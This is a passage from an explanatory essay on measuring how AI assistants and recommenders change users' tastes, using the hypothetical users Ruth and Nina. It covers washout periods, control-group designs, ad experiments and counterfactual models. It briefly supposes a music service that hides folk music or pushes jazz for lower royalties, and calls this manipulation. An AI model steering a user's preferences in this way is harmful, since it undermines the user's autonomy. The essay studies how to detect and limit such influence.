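That last possibility matters for Ruth because the obvious way to estimate her original preference is to look at people who never had an assistant. Someone who never used AI may still cook lentil curry because her sister uses an assistant and brings the dish to every family dinner. A never-assisted group would then show what Ruth would choose without her own assistant while other people still had theirs, rather than what she would choose if nobody had one. That difference would grow as more people used assistants.

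### Minutes, months and decades

The aftereffects in these studies lasted from minutes to decades, but the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| People | Earlier exposure | What is known about timing | What the design cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers after a convoy | 20 minutes of automation | Gaps back to their earlier length after about six minutes | Misjudging distance and worrying less about short gaps |
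| Airline pilots | Much of a career | One test, with no earlier scores | Skills lost through automation and skills that were always weaker |
| Doctors doing colonoscopies | Up to about three months, on some days only | Lower detection during those same months | AI, a heavier caseload and different patients |
| Clinicians treating hydronephrosis | A silent trial of a model | Fewer scans after the trial | Learning from the model and a wider change in practice |
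| People who moved between US states | Years or decades in the old state | Half of the lingering gap left after more than 20 years | Liking, habit and not having tried the alternative |
| Podcast and academic speakers | Since November 2022 | Use of the words rose while ChatGPT remained available | Using ChatGPT, reading from scripts and copying other people |

Only the data on drivers and migrants show how quickly the effect fades. For the doctors, three months is just the period the records cover, and nobody tested whether detection recovered after a longer time without AI. It could have recovered within a week of steady practice, or not at all.

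Longer exposure seems to go with longer aftereffects, but the cases also differ in what people were doing and how quickly they could learn from it. The effects of twenty minutes of automated driving wore off in minutes. Households that received energy reports for two years were still saving electricity more than two years later, and a childhood in one state can influence what someone buys in old age. A driver who follows too closely finds out as soon as the car ahead brakes, while someone who keeps buying the coffee brand popular in her home state has no reason to think anything is wrong.

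So different entries in Ruth's log would probably need washouts of very different lengths. Her sense of a normal portion or grocery bill may resemble a driver's sense of a normal gap, and could readjust within the week. A taste that the assistant has really changed could last as long as a migrant's loyalty to a brand.

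## Whether there is an original preference to recover

Migrants who stay loyal to a brand of coffee got that taste from the shops they grew up with, so it is hard to call the taste natural, or to be sure that they have a natural taste at all. The same doubt applies to Ruth, although the argument so far rests on her having an original preference about meat dinners. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether people already have preferences or form them when they have to choose.

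### Preferences that experience uncovers

Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, the hypothesis holds that each person has coherent preferences but may not act on them at first. Under this hypothesis, people make biased choices when a decision is unfamiliar, but with practice and enough at stake, their choices come to reflect their underlying preferences.

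Experiments in which researchers set an item's value give this some support. If they promise to buy a token back from a participant for $5, the token is worth $5 to her, and they can check whether her choices match that value. According to *Preference Discovery*, when people choose repeatedly, they can converge on the right value, and several other errors and biases often shrink.

On this view an assistant might help people find out what they like. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) models people who can learn what they like only by trying it. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people may never try everything they would enjoy. They are especially unlikely to learn whether they like things that are rare or expensive, or that they expect to dislike.

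Suppose Ruth enjoys toast at 6 out of 10 and would enjoy lentil curry at 8, but before she first tried the curry she expected it to be only a 4. Left alone, she would never have cooked it or found out she was wrong. If she had expected a fish pie to be a 9 when it was really a 5, she would have made it once and corrected the mistake. Experience corrects optimism more often than pessimism, which is why Delaney and colleagues expect people to grow too pessimistic about things they haven't tried.

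If an assistant had persuaded Ruth to try the curry, it would have corrected a mistake. Her choices in the unassisted week would then be contaminated, meaning they differ from her original preference, but they would still be the better guide to what she enjoys. A system that subtracted the assistant's influence would bring the mistake back.

That argument holds only if the assistant widens what Ruth tries. If it offered her thirty lentil recipes and no fish, she would get plenty of practice, but only in a narrow range of cooking. Her choices would settle, but in the model by Delaney and colleagues, choices can settle without reaching a person's true preferences.

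Ferreira and Gravel acknowledge in *Revealing preference discovery* that the experimental evidence is also mixed. They cite several experiments in which choices moved closer to standards of rationality with experience. Sugden and his colleagues often found that people kept violating those standards after repeated practice with real money. Both groups cite the same 2001 paper by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden. The two readings are compatible because choices can become more consistent without becoming fully consistent.

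A deeper problem is that the models assume people have stable underlying preferences. In the token experiments, the researchers supplied the preference. The results show that people can find a preference that exists, but they do not show that Ruth has always had one about lentils.

### Preferences put together on the spot

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the rival view, that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it. In their best-known demonstration, people compare two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Kanwal and Tran, who build on this research, add that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. They conclude that measuring a preference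 helps form it.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe two experiments that bear directly on Ruth's week. In one, the median value students put on a coffee mug was $3.12 if they chose between the mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 if they were given the mug first and then asked whether they would sell it. In the other, workers picked a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

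Suppose Ruth's assistant plans her dinners on Sunday after lunch. During the week without it, she decides in the shop at six o'clock, when she is hungry. She would probably buy different food even if the assistant had not changed her at all. If she constructs her preferences as she chooses, the week replaces the assistant's influence with that of hunger and of a supermarket that arranges its shelves for its own purposes, rather than revealing an original preference.

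But people don't construct every preference from scratch. Film viewers predicted their own ratings fairly well a month or more ahead, students whose prices for products were arbitrary still mostly agreed on which products were worth more, and migrants kept buying their old brands. *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes how experience often narrows the range of products a consumer finds acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that choosing changes preferences mainly when they were already weak or uncertain.

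In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) offer a milder version that can accommodate this stability. They suggest that a person first judges the options by each thing she values, such as health, cost and pleasure, then weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. Her preferences can be stable because the values she builds them from are stable. Someone who hates coriander, for example, will reject it every time without storing a ranking of every dish that contains it.

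Both views therefore allow Ruth's choices to become stable with experience, so stability alone can't show which view is right. If experience uncovers a preference, Ruth should end up making much the same choices whatever the assistant first suggested, but if experience builds one, the first suggestion may continue to influence her. The first number had a lasting effect in the experiment with unpleasant sounds, which favours construction, but the experienced card traders showed no such effect. Each view may be right about some of Ruth's choices, since she may discover her preferences about steak but construct her preferences about savings.

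For some choices, Ruth may have no preference even while she is choosing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss preferential gaps, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Ruth might face a smaller gap between putting 80 euros into savings and spending it on a train ticket to see her sister. She has to do something with the money, so the log will record a preference she doesn't have.

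### The rational agent inside

When people's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria puts the fruit, some behavioural economists treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes. They then try to work out what each person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this preference purification. They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent thinks.

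Even if it is irrational to value a mug more than twice as highly because you already own it, that doesn't establish whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the right value. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier. When energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has probably made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever she thinks of them. There is no similar standard for ranking an apple against a chocolate bar, or lentils against steak.

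Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends purified preferences. He questions the claims that they have no basis in psychology and that there is little evidence about them. His example is a woman who cares about her health and regrets each of her sugar binges. Her own concerns are enough to show that she would skip the cake if she were fully rational, and he sees no need to imagine a second person inside her. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, were not persuaded. The example is convincing because her regret and her concern for her health both favor skipping the cake, whereas Ruth's feelings about lentils may conflict.

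The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested letting people decide which of their own choices count. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman argued that people often feel that some choices express their "true self" better than others, for instance those made calmly and with time to think. He accepted that people sometimes cannot say which of their conflicting answers is the true one. Sugden doubts that people think in terms of a true self as much as Kahneman supposed, or that they consistently identify it with their calmer choices.

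Kahneman's approach could favor the assisted weeks over the unassisted one. If asked which weeks express her better, Ruth might well choose the assisted ones, because she then eats as she means to instead of buying whatever she fancies at six o'clock. But she would be giving that answer after two years with the assistant. If she answered differently during her week without it, there would be no obvious way to choose between the two answers.

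An engineer who sees the assistant as a layer around the real Ruth holds much the same view that Infante and colleagues reject. Removing the assistant shows how she chooses in a different situation, but that situation doesn't make her choices more truly her own.

### What she would have chosen with a different past

None of these objections rules out the factual question of what Ruth would choose in the shop on a hungry Monday had she never had an assistant. A mug may have no true value to a student, but the experiment still shows that receiving one first raised the median valuation by $4. Researchers can likewise ask about Ruth's choice without supposing that the answer comes from a truer self. They would be asking about Ruth with all her biases and only her past changed, whereas purification keeps her past and changes how she reasons.

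The constructed view does show that the question has to be about a particular setting. Here are some invented figures for the share of dinners that are vegetarian.

| Past | Planned on Sunday after lunch | Chosen in the shop while hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Never had an assistant | 60% | 40% |
| Had an assistant for two years | 75% | 50% |

There are two original shares of vegetarian dinners, 60% when planning on Sundays and 40% when choosing in the shop, and neither is more original than the other. Carryover from the assistant is 15 percentage points for Sunday planning and 10 in the shop, so an unassisted week of choosing in the shop would give a reading of 50%. If the system used that figure to plan on Sundays, it would offer fewer vegetarian dinners than the 60% a never-assisted person would plan, although the assistant's influence had raised the reading.

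A single person's original preference may be only a probability. If Ruth is torn between two dishes, there may be no fact about which she would have picked on a particular Monday, but there can still be a fact about how often she would have picked each.

### One taste for jazz and three ways to acquire it

Even if researchers could answer the factual question exactly, they would still need to know whether the assistant had taught people something or distorted what they want. A music service has recommended jazz to Nina, another hypothetical user, for two years. When the service stops recommending anything for a week, jazz makes up 40% of her listening. If it had never recommended jazz, the figure would be 10%.

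Perhaps the service informed her. It explained how the players in a quartet respond to one another, suggested recordings to start with, and mentioned that some people never take to jazz. She now hears things in the music that she used to miss.

Or perhaps the AI explained nothing and added jazz to every playlist until the style became familiar. Nina then grew fond of jazz without learning anything in particular about it.

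The service may also have hidden the alternatives. The folk music she would have loved just as much stopped appearing in her search results, and jazz was the best of what was left. Folk is back in the results during her week without recommendations, but she no longer thinks to look for it.

The log and the original preference are the same in all three versions, so the carryover is always 30 points. Even a perfect estimate of carryover cannot separate learning from distortion, because they differ in how the change came about. Plott's hypothesis fits the first version best, since Nina may always have been someone who would love jazz once she knew how to listen to it. But she may equally have acquired a new taste, and the log can't show which happened.

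Playing her some folk would be a partial test. If jazz then fell to 20% of her listening within a month, much of the 40% came from not being offered folk. If it stayed at 40%, she has come to prefer jazz, though the service would still have limited what she could come to like, and she had no say in that.

### What to do with Nina's choices

One answer is to serve informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew more. The 40% would then count as Nina's preference in the version where the service taught her about jazz, since the 10% is the preference of someone who knows less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because people also go through genuine changes in what they value. Some practise an art to appreciate it better, and others simply drift. After such a change, a person's preferences may be no better informed or more rational than before,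 as is the case for Nina after two years of jazz in her playlists. In the version where folk was hidden, her taste has adapted to what was available, and philosophers have long regarded such adapted preferences as a poor measure of what is good for someone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standard of a good assistant rather than aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, earlier or later. A good assistant remains unsure of what a person wants and doesn't assume that her choices in one context hold in another. It also lets her values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Such a system would treat the 40% as evidence about what Nina values in music. It would keep offering jazz, bring back the folk and perhaps ask her what she likes about each, without steering her towards either 40% or 10%.

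This standard clearly applies to the hidden folk music, but it is unclear how it applies to the playlists. If the service kept including jazz because listeners with similar tastes liked it, Nina's new taste looks like drift. If the service did so because it paid lower royalties on jazz, most people would call that manipulation, even though she heard the same tracks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. They think society will have to agree on what a good assistant does.

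Franklin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, would consult Nina's own views about her tastes. They distinguish meta-preferences, about what she wants her preferences to be, from preference-change preferences, about how she wants them to form. She might be glad that she loves jazz but still object if a service got her to love it by hiding folk music from her.

Franklin and colleagues also draw on Colburn's argument that influencing people without their awareness interferes with their autonomy, because they cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, learning and deliberately cultivating a taste are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. If Nina came to like jazz by learning about it, she can explain why she likes it. If she prefers it because she lost sight of folk, she would give the wrong explanation, since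 she thinks she compared jazz with everything else. Frequent playing is an intermediate case that depends largely on whether she noticed it. If she can say that jazz grew on her because it was always on, she understands the cause well enough.

A system built on these ideas would check Nina's unassisted choices against what she says about her tastes and how she wants them to change. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so if Nina mildly wishes she were a folk fan but loves jazz, the system should keep playing jazz. However, the assistant may have influenced her meta-preferences too, which would make them a less reliable check. After two years of recommendations, she may see nothing wrong with a service that decides what she hears.

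Kanwal and Tran want the system to limit its influence in advance. They treat alignment as improving a person's well-being within constraints on how the system may change her. One constraint limits how far the system can be expected to move her preferences from a baseline course of development, and also limits the total of those distances over time. Another forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences. A third depends on whether she would, looking back, endorse what happened.

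The table applies these constraints to Nina, assuming a maximum distance of 20 percentage points and a music teacher who would have brought her to 35% jazz.

| Constraint | Informed about jazz | Heard jazz often | Folk hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a baseline without recommendations | Broken (30 points) | Broken (30 points) | Broken (30 points) |
| Distance from a baseline with the teacher | Met (5 points) | Met (5 points) | Met (5 points) |
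| No increase in factual error | Met | Met | Broken if she now believes that she would like little else |
| Endorsement in hindsight | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met if she never learns what the service hid |

Under a limit on the size of the change, all three versions pass or all three fail, depending on the baseline. Endorsement in hindsight has the same weakness as asking Bob about conspiracy theories after he has come to believe them. The constraint on factual error works better, but only if hiding folk left Nina with a false belief. Kanwal and Tran also want a system that is unsure of a person's preferences to keep that person's future options open, and this counts most clearly against hiding folk.

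Kanwal and Tran would treat the choices from Nina's week as one piece of evidence about a state that the system can't observe directly. If those choices suggest that she has moved 30 points from the baseline and the limit is 20, the system should stop promoting jazz. They would also count the week itself as an influence, since the way a system collects preferences helps shape them. They present this as a starting point and leave others to choose the limits and the measure of distance.

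Frequent exposure is the hardest version to judge because so many ordinary tastes begin that way. Nina's 10% has a history too, perhaps in the music her parents played in the car. If unexplained exposure disqualified a taste, it would disqualify her original preference too. But the service may have been trying to increase her use of a product, which her parents were not. It could be right to stop the practice that produced her liking for jazz without trying to change the liking itself.

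Ruth's two missing meat dinners probably have several causes. Good recipes taught her what lentils can be, lentils turned up so often that they became familiar, and the assistant may have stopped suggesting the roast she used to make. The log of her unassisted week shows that she ate one meat dinner, but not why she ate fewer than before. To tell how much of the change came from learning and how much from distortion, someone would also need a record of what the assistant told her, repeated and left out.

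## Ways to obtain a better baseline

A record of what the assistant suggested would help explain why Ruth eats less meat, but measuring the change requires something to compare her with. The ideal comparison is Ruth as she would be after the same two years without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Researchers must use a substitute, such as an old record, a group of other people or a simulation.

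### A record from before the assistant

The easiest substitute is a log of Ruth's choices from before she had an assistant. A company could ask new users to record what they choose for a month before the assistant makes its first suggestion. Such a log would replace the average with Ruth's own baseline in the earlier sum.

The record becomes outdated, however, because other things also change her preferences, as her doctor's warning did. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" standard and warn that a system built only to satisfy them would act to keep people's tastes from changing.

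An outdated record of people's preferences can still be useful in a randomised study. Researchers can use it to check whether the groups started out alike and to adjust for differences between people that existed before anyone had an assistant.

### People who never had one

A never-assisted group provides a baseline that stays current, because its members live through the same two years as everyone else. Researchers recruit people who have no assistant, randomly assign some to continue without one and the rest to receive one, and later compare the two groups during a week when nobody has AI. The never-assisted group's average estimates the average original preference, and the gap between the groups estimates the average carryover.

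Comparing the never-assisted and formerly assisted groups does not reveal Ruth's own original preference, or even how many people the assistant changed. Suppose that on one Monday 60% of the never-assisted group and 70% of the formerly assisted group cook a vegetarian dinner. The assistant may have turned 10% of people towards vegetarian dinners and nobody away from them, but the figures would be the same if it had turned 40% towards them and 30% away. The assistant could therefore have changed anywhere from 10% to 70% of people, and recruiting more participants would not narrow that range.

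The comparison also assumes that one person's assistant does not affect another person's choices. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper on online experiments at Microsoft, warns that social networks can break this assumption. Researchers could assign whole towns to one condition or the other, which would keep most friends and relatives in the same group. But they would need many towns, and AI-written recipes would still reach all of them.

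Some participants in the comparison group will also get an assistant on their own. Suppose that former users average 75% vegetarian dinners and people who never had an assistant average 60%. If 30% of the comparison group secretly used one as much as the former users did, that group would average 64.5%, and carryover would appear to be 10.5 points instead of 15. Cruces and colleagues estimated that 13% of their control group broke the rules in a single session, so compliance would be hard to maintain for two years.

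Suitable people are also getting harder to find. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The company's February figure was just over 900 million, according to the Chinese news site DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The September figure is equivalent to about one person in seven worldwide. In a country where most adults have tried an assistant, those who haven't may be unusually old, wary of AI or fond of making their own decisions. Random assignment among them would still give a fair comparison, but the result might not apply to someone like Ruth.

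### Different start dates

Researchers who can't withhold the assistant for good can vary when people receive it. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a version in which randomly chosen groups start one after another, like the rungs of a ladder. In any later period t, the researchers calculate

effect of longer use = average of the group that started in period 1 − average of the group that started in period t.

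Both groups use the same assistant at the same time, so the season and the latest software update affect both. They differ in how long they have used it.

To learn about original preferences, the researchers would then switch the assistant off for all the groups on one date and compare the readings by length of use, which they might hope to project back to zero use. Suppose the original share of vegetarian dinners is 60%, and carryover raises that share by up to 15 points, closing half of the remaining distance to that ceiling every six months. The readings would be 67.5% after six months of use, 71.3% after twelve and 74.1% after twenty-four. A straight line through the first two points gives 63.8% at zero use, and a line through the last two gives 68.4%, so the researchers would have to know the right curve already to get 60%.

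Many start dates also require many people. If researchers split n people into k equal groups, the variance of the estimate is 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance between people in one period. Sadeghi and colleagues prefer two groups, one with the new feature and one without, and track how the gap between them has changed since the first period. The variance is then 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between one person's results in two periods. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the ladder's variance is seven times that of the two-group design.

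In their simulation, the true learning rate was 0.333. The two-group method gave an average of 0.339 with a standard error of 0.05, while the ladder gave 0.581 with a standard error above 2, which is too imprecise to be useful. But the two-group method counts any change in the assistant's effect over time as learning. If people are more willing to accept a salad in July than in January, the method would attribute the increase to six months of practice with the assistant.

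Both methods treat learning in the first period as zero. In the tissue experiments, people seemed to pick up the AI's rule within minutes, so researchers using month-long periods could miss most of a similar effect.

### Different lengths of pause

Researchers can trace how carryover fades by randomly assigning former users to breaks of different lengths before they log any choices. One group might go without the assistant for a week, another for four weeks and a third for twelve. Staggering the start dates lets the researchers measure everyone in the same week, with the same food in the shops.

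A longer break alone can't reveal the original preference, because some carryover may be permanent. Fitting a curve to several readings is also unreliable, because a small error in one reading can cause a much larger error in the predicted final level. In the earlier invented example, the readings were 75% when assistance ended, 70% after two weeks and 67.5% after four, and they were heading towards 65%. If chance raised the last reading by one point to 68.5%, a curve of the same form would level off at 67.9%, about three points too high. If chance lowered it by one point to 66.5%, the curve would level off at 58.3%, nearly seven points too low.

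Participants who rely most on the assistant find long breaks hard and are the most likely to drop out or cheat. The assistant may also have influenced them most. If they leave the twelve-week group, that group's average carryover will fall, and carryover will seem to fade faster than it does.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's search advertising team faced a similar measurement problem. People may learn to ignore ads after often seeing poor ones, or become more willing to click after seeing good ones. But the ads on today's page also affect today's clicks, and this direct effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report that these variations could hide the learning they wanted to measure and were "basically impossible" to correct for with a statistical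 model.

In one advertising experiment design, two randomly chosen groups first see the same ads, to check that they behave alike. Then one group sees version A and the other sees version B, usually for about three months. In the final stage, called the post-period, both groups see the same ads again, so any remaining difference in clicking comes from what they saw earlier.

The following invented figures apply this to dinners. One assistant offers a balanced menu and the other favours vegetarian dishes.

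| Stage | Balanced menu first | Vegetarian menu first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: same menu | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Three months: different menus | 62% | 80% | 18 points |
| Afterwards: same balanced menu | 62% | 70% | 8 points |

The last row shows that past suggestions account for eight points. If the two effects are additive, the menu in front of people accounts for the other ten.

One drawback is that the answer comes only after months of treatment. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a second comparison. Each day they took a new random sample of users from a large pool that normally saw version A, showed them version B for that day only, and compared them with people who had been seeing version B all along. Both groups saw version B that day, so the team could attribute differences between them to earlier exposure and track the learning as it developed. Across ten changes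 to the ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at a similar rate each time.

Google acted on this research by halving the number of ads on its mobile search pages. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), a paper by Google researchers, describes the cut and argues that the method would also work outside advertising.

This test should work for assistants too, with some changes. If former users and never-assisted people both spend a week without AI, that week is a post-period, and the gap between their choices is carryover. But only the former users would experience a change that week, so part of the gap could be their reaction to losing the assistant. Researchers could check this by instead giving both groups an assistant with the same fixed menu, so that only the never-assisted group would find having an assistant new. If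 the two versions of the test gave similar gaps, reaction to the change would probably not be the main cause.

The menu would have to be fixed because an ordinary assistant would remember Ruth and offer her different dishes than it would offer a stranger. The Google team also had trouble keeping people in their groups. It tracked them by their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, and Sadeghi and colleagues point out that users who reset their cookies can move to another group.

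Hohnhold and colleagues measured learning only for groups, by comparing versions of a service that showed ads. Researchers could compare two assistants in a similar way even if everyone used an assistant. This could show which choices a different assistant would have changed, but it would miss any influence the two assistants shared.

### Clearing traces and taking the effort out

Some carryover remains in Ruth's surroundings, like the accounts that people on X kept following, and researchers could remove it before measuring anything. They could empty her saved shopping list, suspend the standing order to her savings account and wait until she has used up the lentils. If they did this for a random half of former users, the difference between the halves would show how much of the carryover came from their surroundings.

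It is harder to decide what should replace the food and standing order that the assistant arranged. Without the assistant, Ruth would still have had food in her cupboard, and she might have set up a standing order herself. Clearing everything therefore puts her in a situation she would not have been in with or without the assistant. A closer match would be to stock her kitchen and set up her accounts the way people who have never had an assistant do. She would also have to agree to this, since suspending the standing order for a study could leave her with less money.

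Restoring lost skill raises the same question of how far to go. A cooking course could make Ruth a better cook than she would have been without the assistant, and might also give her a taste for the teacher's favourite dishes. It is simpler to offer her curry and toast that somebody else has made. This sets the felt effort c in the earlier formula to zero, so her choice no longer depends on how badly she now cooks. The test works less well for reading a long article, where the effort is hard to separate from the activity, and it doesn't correct for habits or anchors.

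### Random suggestions and choosing first

An assistant could also produce better evidence while it is in use. Suppose it rates 200 recipes as about equally suitable for Ruth, and a coin toss for each one decides whether it may ever suggest that recipe to her. During her weeks without the assistant, she can still find any of them in a cookbook or online. If she then cooks the suggested recipes more often than the withheld ones, the suggestions are probably the reason.

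Unlike a comparison with the never-assisted group, this design gives a result for Ruth herself. In four weeks off spread over a year, she might cook 18 dinners from the suggested half and six from the withheld half. If each dinner were an independent choice, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But people repeat their favourites, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

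The comparison relies on the doubtful assumption that suggesting one recipe doesn't affect how often she cooks another. A suggested dal may give her a taste for a lentil soup from the withheld half, which would hide some of the assistant's influence. Every suggested dish she cooks also leaves one less evening for the withheld ones, which would exaggerate it. If the assistant had turned her towards vegetarian food in general, she might cook more from both halves equally, and comparing them wouldn't show that influence.

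Choosing among recipes that suit Ruth equally well hardly inconveniences her, but it doesn't show whether she likes foods that the assistant has rarely offered. *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* (Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) describes this trade-off for recommenders in general. To discover more of its users' interests, a system has to show them things it is unsure about, and some of those recommendations will be bad. To find out whether Ruth would like fish, the assistant would have to suggest it on some evenings when she would prefer something else.

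The assistant could also ask Ruth what she wants for dinner before showing her any suggestions. This would provide a record all year round, and she would keep practising meal planning. But it would remove only the influence of that evening's suggestions. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered before they saw the network's answer, and their answers still drifted towards it. Ruth may also stop giving the question much thought, since she got an assistant so that she could plan less.

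### Reconstructing a past without the assistant

The logs from Ruth's assisted years might contain enough information to estimate how her tastes would have developed without the assistant. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to estimate how a user's preferences would have changed if she had used a different recommender from the beginning. Their data are the lists that each user saw and the item she picked from each.

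They start by assuming they know how tastes turn into choices, using the same formula as in the earlier example of lentils and steak. They see an assumption of this kind as almost unavoidable, because nobody can observe a taste directly.

A neural network then estimates what the user liked at the start. It can't learn from correct answers, because nobody has any. Instead, the researchers hide the user's first choice, give the network all her later lists and choices, and train it to produce starting tastes that would make the hidden choice likely. Afterwards they bring the first choice back in with Bayes' rule:

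P(starting tastes | all choices) ∝ P(first choice | starting tastes, first list) × P(starting tastes | later lists and choices).

Next, a second network learns how tastes change. The researchers give it the estimate of the user's starting tastes and train it to reproduce the choices she later made from the lists she saw.

Finally, they replay her history with a different recommender. The new recommender produces a list, the second network predicts her tastes at that point, and the computer draws a choice using the formula's probabilities. That list and choice become part of her simulated history, and the process repeats. Many replays give a range of tastes she might have had by now. For Ruth, each replayed evening would offer the supermarket shelf instead of the assistant's menu.

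Carroll and colleagues tested their model only on simulated users, because they needed to know the true tastes to check the estimates. They generated 10,000 histories of ten choices each and trained the model on 7,500 of them. It predicted a user's next tastes about as well as a calculation that used the exact rules by which the simulated tastes changed, even when the researchers gave the model a somewhat incorrect choice formula. It also predicted well how tastes would shift across a whole group under random recommendations.

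The estimates were much less accurate about amounts. For the recommender whose true score was −1.09 on the tastes formed under random recommendations, the estimate was 2.05. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, which may be enough to choose between two products, but planning how many meat dinners to give Ruth requires the amount. The tests also did not use the full replay for individual users. A random recommender shows everyone the same mix, so the tests could estimate the tastes directly.

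The task would be harder with real people. Different tastes can produce the same choices, so the network could fit the choices well and still infer the wrong tastes. The first network also recovers only a person's starting tastes, not the beliefs and skills that affected how those tastes developed. And the logs don't record the warning from Ruth's doctor, so the model could easily attribute the warning's effect to the assistant.

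The most serious difficulty is that the networks learn from people who had a recommender. Carroll and colleagues warn that estimates may suffer when the new recommender differs a lot from those in the training data, and having no assistant at all would be a very large difference. The random recommendations they use in place of no recommender are still suggestions. The networks would need histories from never-assisted people to learn how tastes develop without suggestions. The statistical method therefore doesn't replace a never-assisted group, although it might turn the group's average into an estimate for one person.

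### A study that combines the comparisons

In an invented study, researchers recruit people who have no assistant. They log these people's dinners for a month, find that 56% are vegetarian, and then randomly assign the people to seven groups. One group never gets an assistant, three use one for three months, and three use one for two years. Within each set of three, the groups stop using it one, four and twelve weeks before the measurement. The researchers stagger the start dates so that they can measure all seven groups in the same week. The two-year group with the longest break starts first, almost two years before the three-month group with the shortest.

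In the measured week, 60% of the never-assisted group's dinners are vegetarian. The other groups' figures are as follows.

| Length of use | 1 week off | 4 weeks off | 12 weeks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Two years | 74% | 70% | 68% |

Different pairs of figures answer different questions.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much would people have changed anyway? | Never-assisted group, now and in the first month | 4 points |
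| How far is an unassisted week from the original preference after two years of use? | Two years of use and one week off, against never assisted | 14 points |
| How much of that fades over a longer break? | Two years of use, one week off against twelve | 6 points |
| How much remains after twelve weeks? | Two years of use and twelve weeks off, against never assisted | 8 points |
| Does longer use leave more behind? | Two years of use against three months, with equal breaks | 8 points at every break |

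Leaving out any part of the design would make some of these results misleading. Without the never-assisted group, the two-year figures of 74%, 70% and 68% would appear to be settling near the original preference. With only the three-month groups, researchers would conclude that a twelve-week washout is long enough, but it would leave eight points of carryover in people like Ruth.

The study would have to be large. If people's weekly shares of vegetarian dinners have a standard deviation of 30 points, a study with 900 people in each group, or 6,300 in all, would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points on a difference between two groups. That is enough to detect the 14 points, but not to tell 62% from 60%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 48,000 people. Adjusting for the logs from the first month would cut that number by roughly a quarter if people's earlier and later shares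 had a correlation of 0.5.

Even a study of that size would have trouble separating the effect of length of use from the effect of the software version. The two-year groups would have spent much of their time with older versions of the assistant, while the three-month groups would have used only the latest one. The researchers could keep everyone on the same version for two years, but then they would be studying an assistant that most people had stopped using.

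The results would still be averages, so the researchers could not simply subtract 14 points from Ruth's log. But they could use the study to test the kind of reconstruction that Carroll and colleagues propose. They would use the model to replay the two-year users' histories without the assistant, then compare the average result with the 60% in the never-assisted group. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the two figures should agree if the model is accurate. Agreement would not prove the estimate right for any one person, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But if the replay gave 66%, the researchers would know that the model was wrong before anyone applied it to Ruth.
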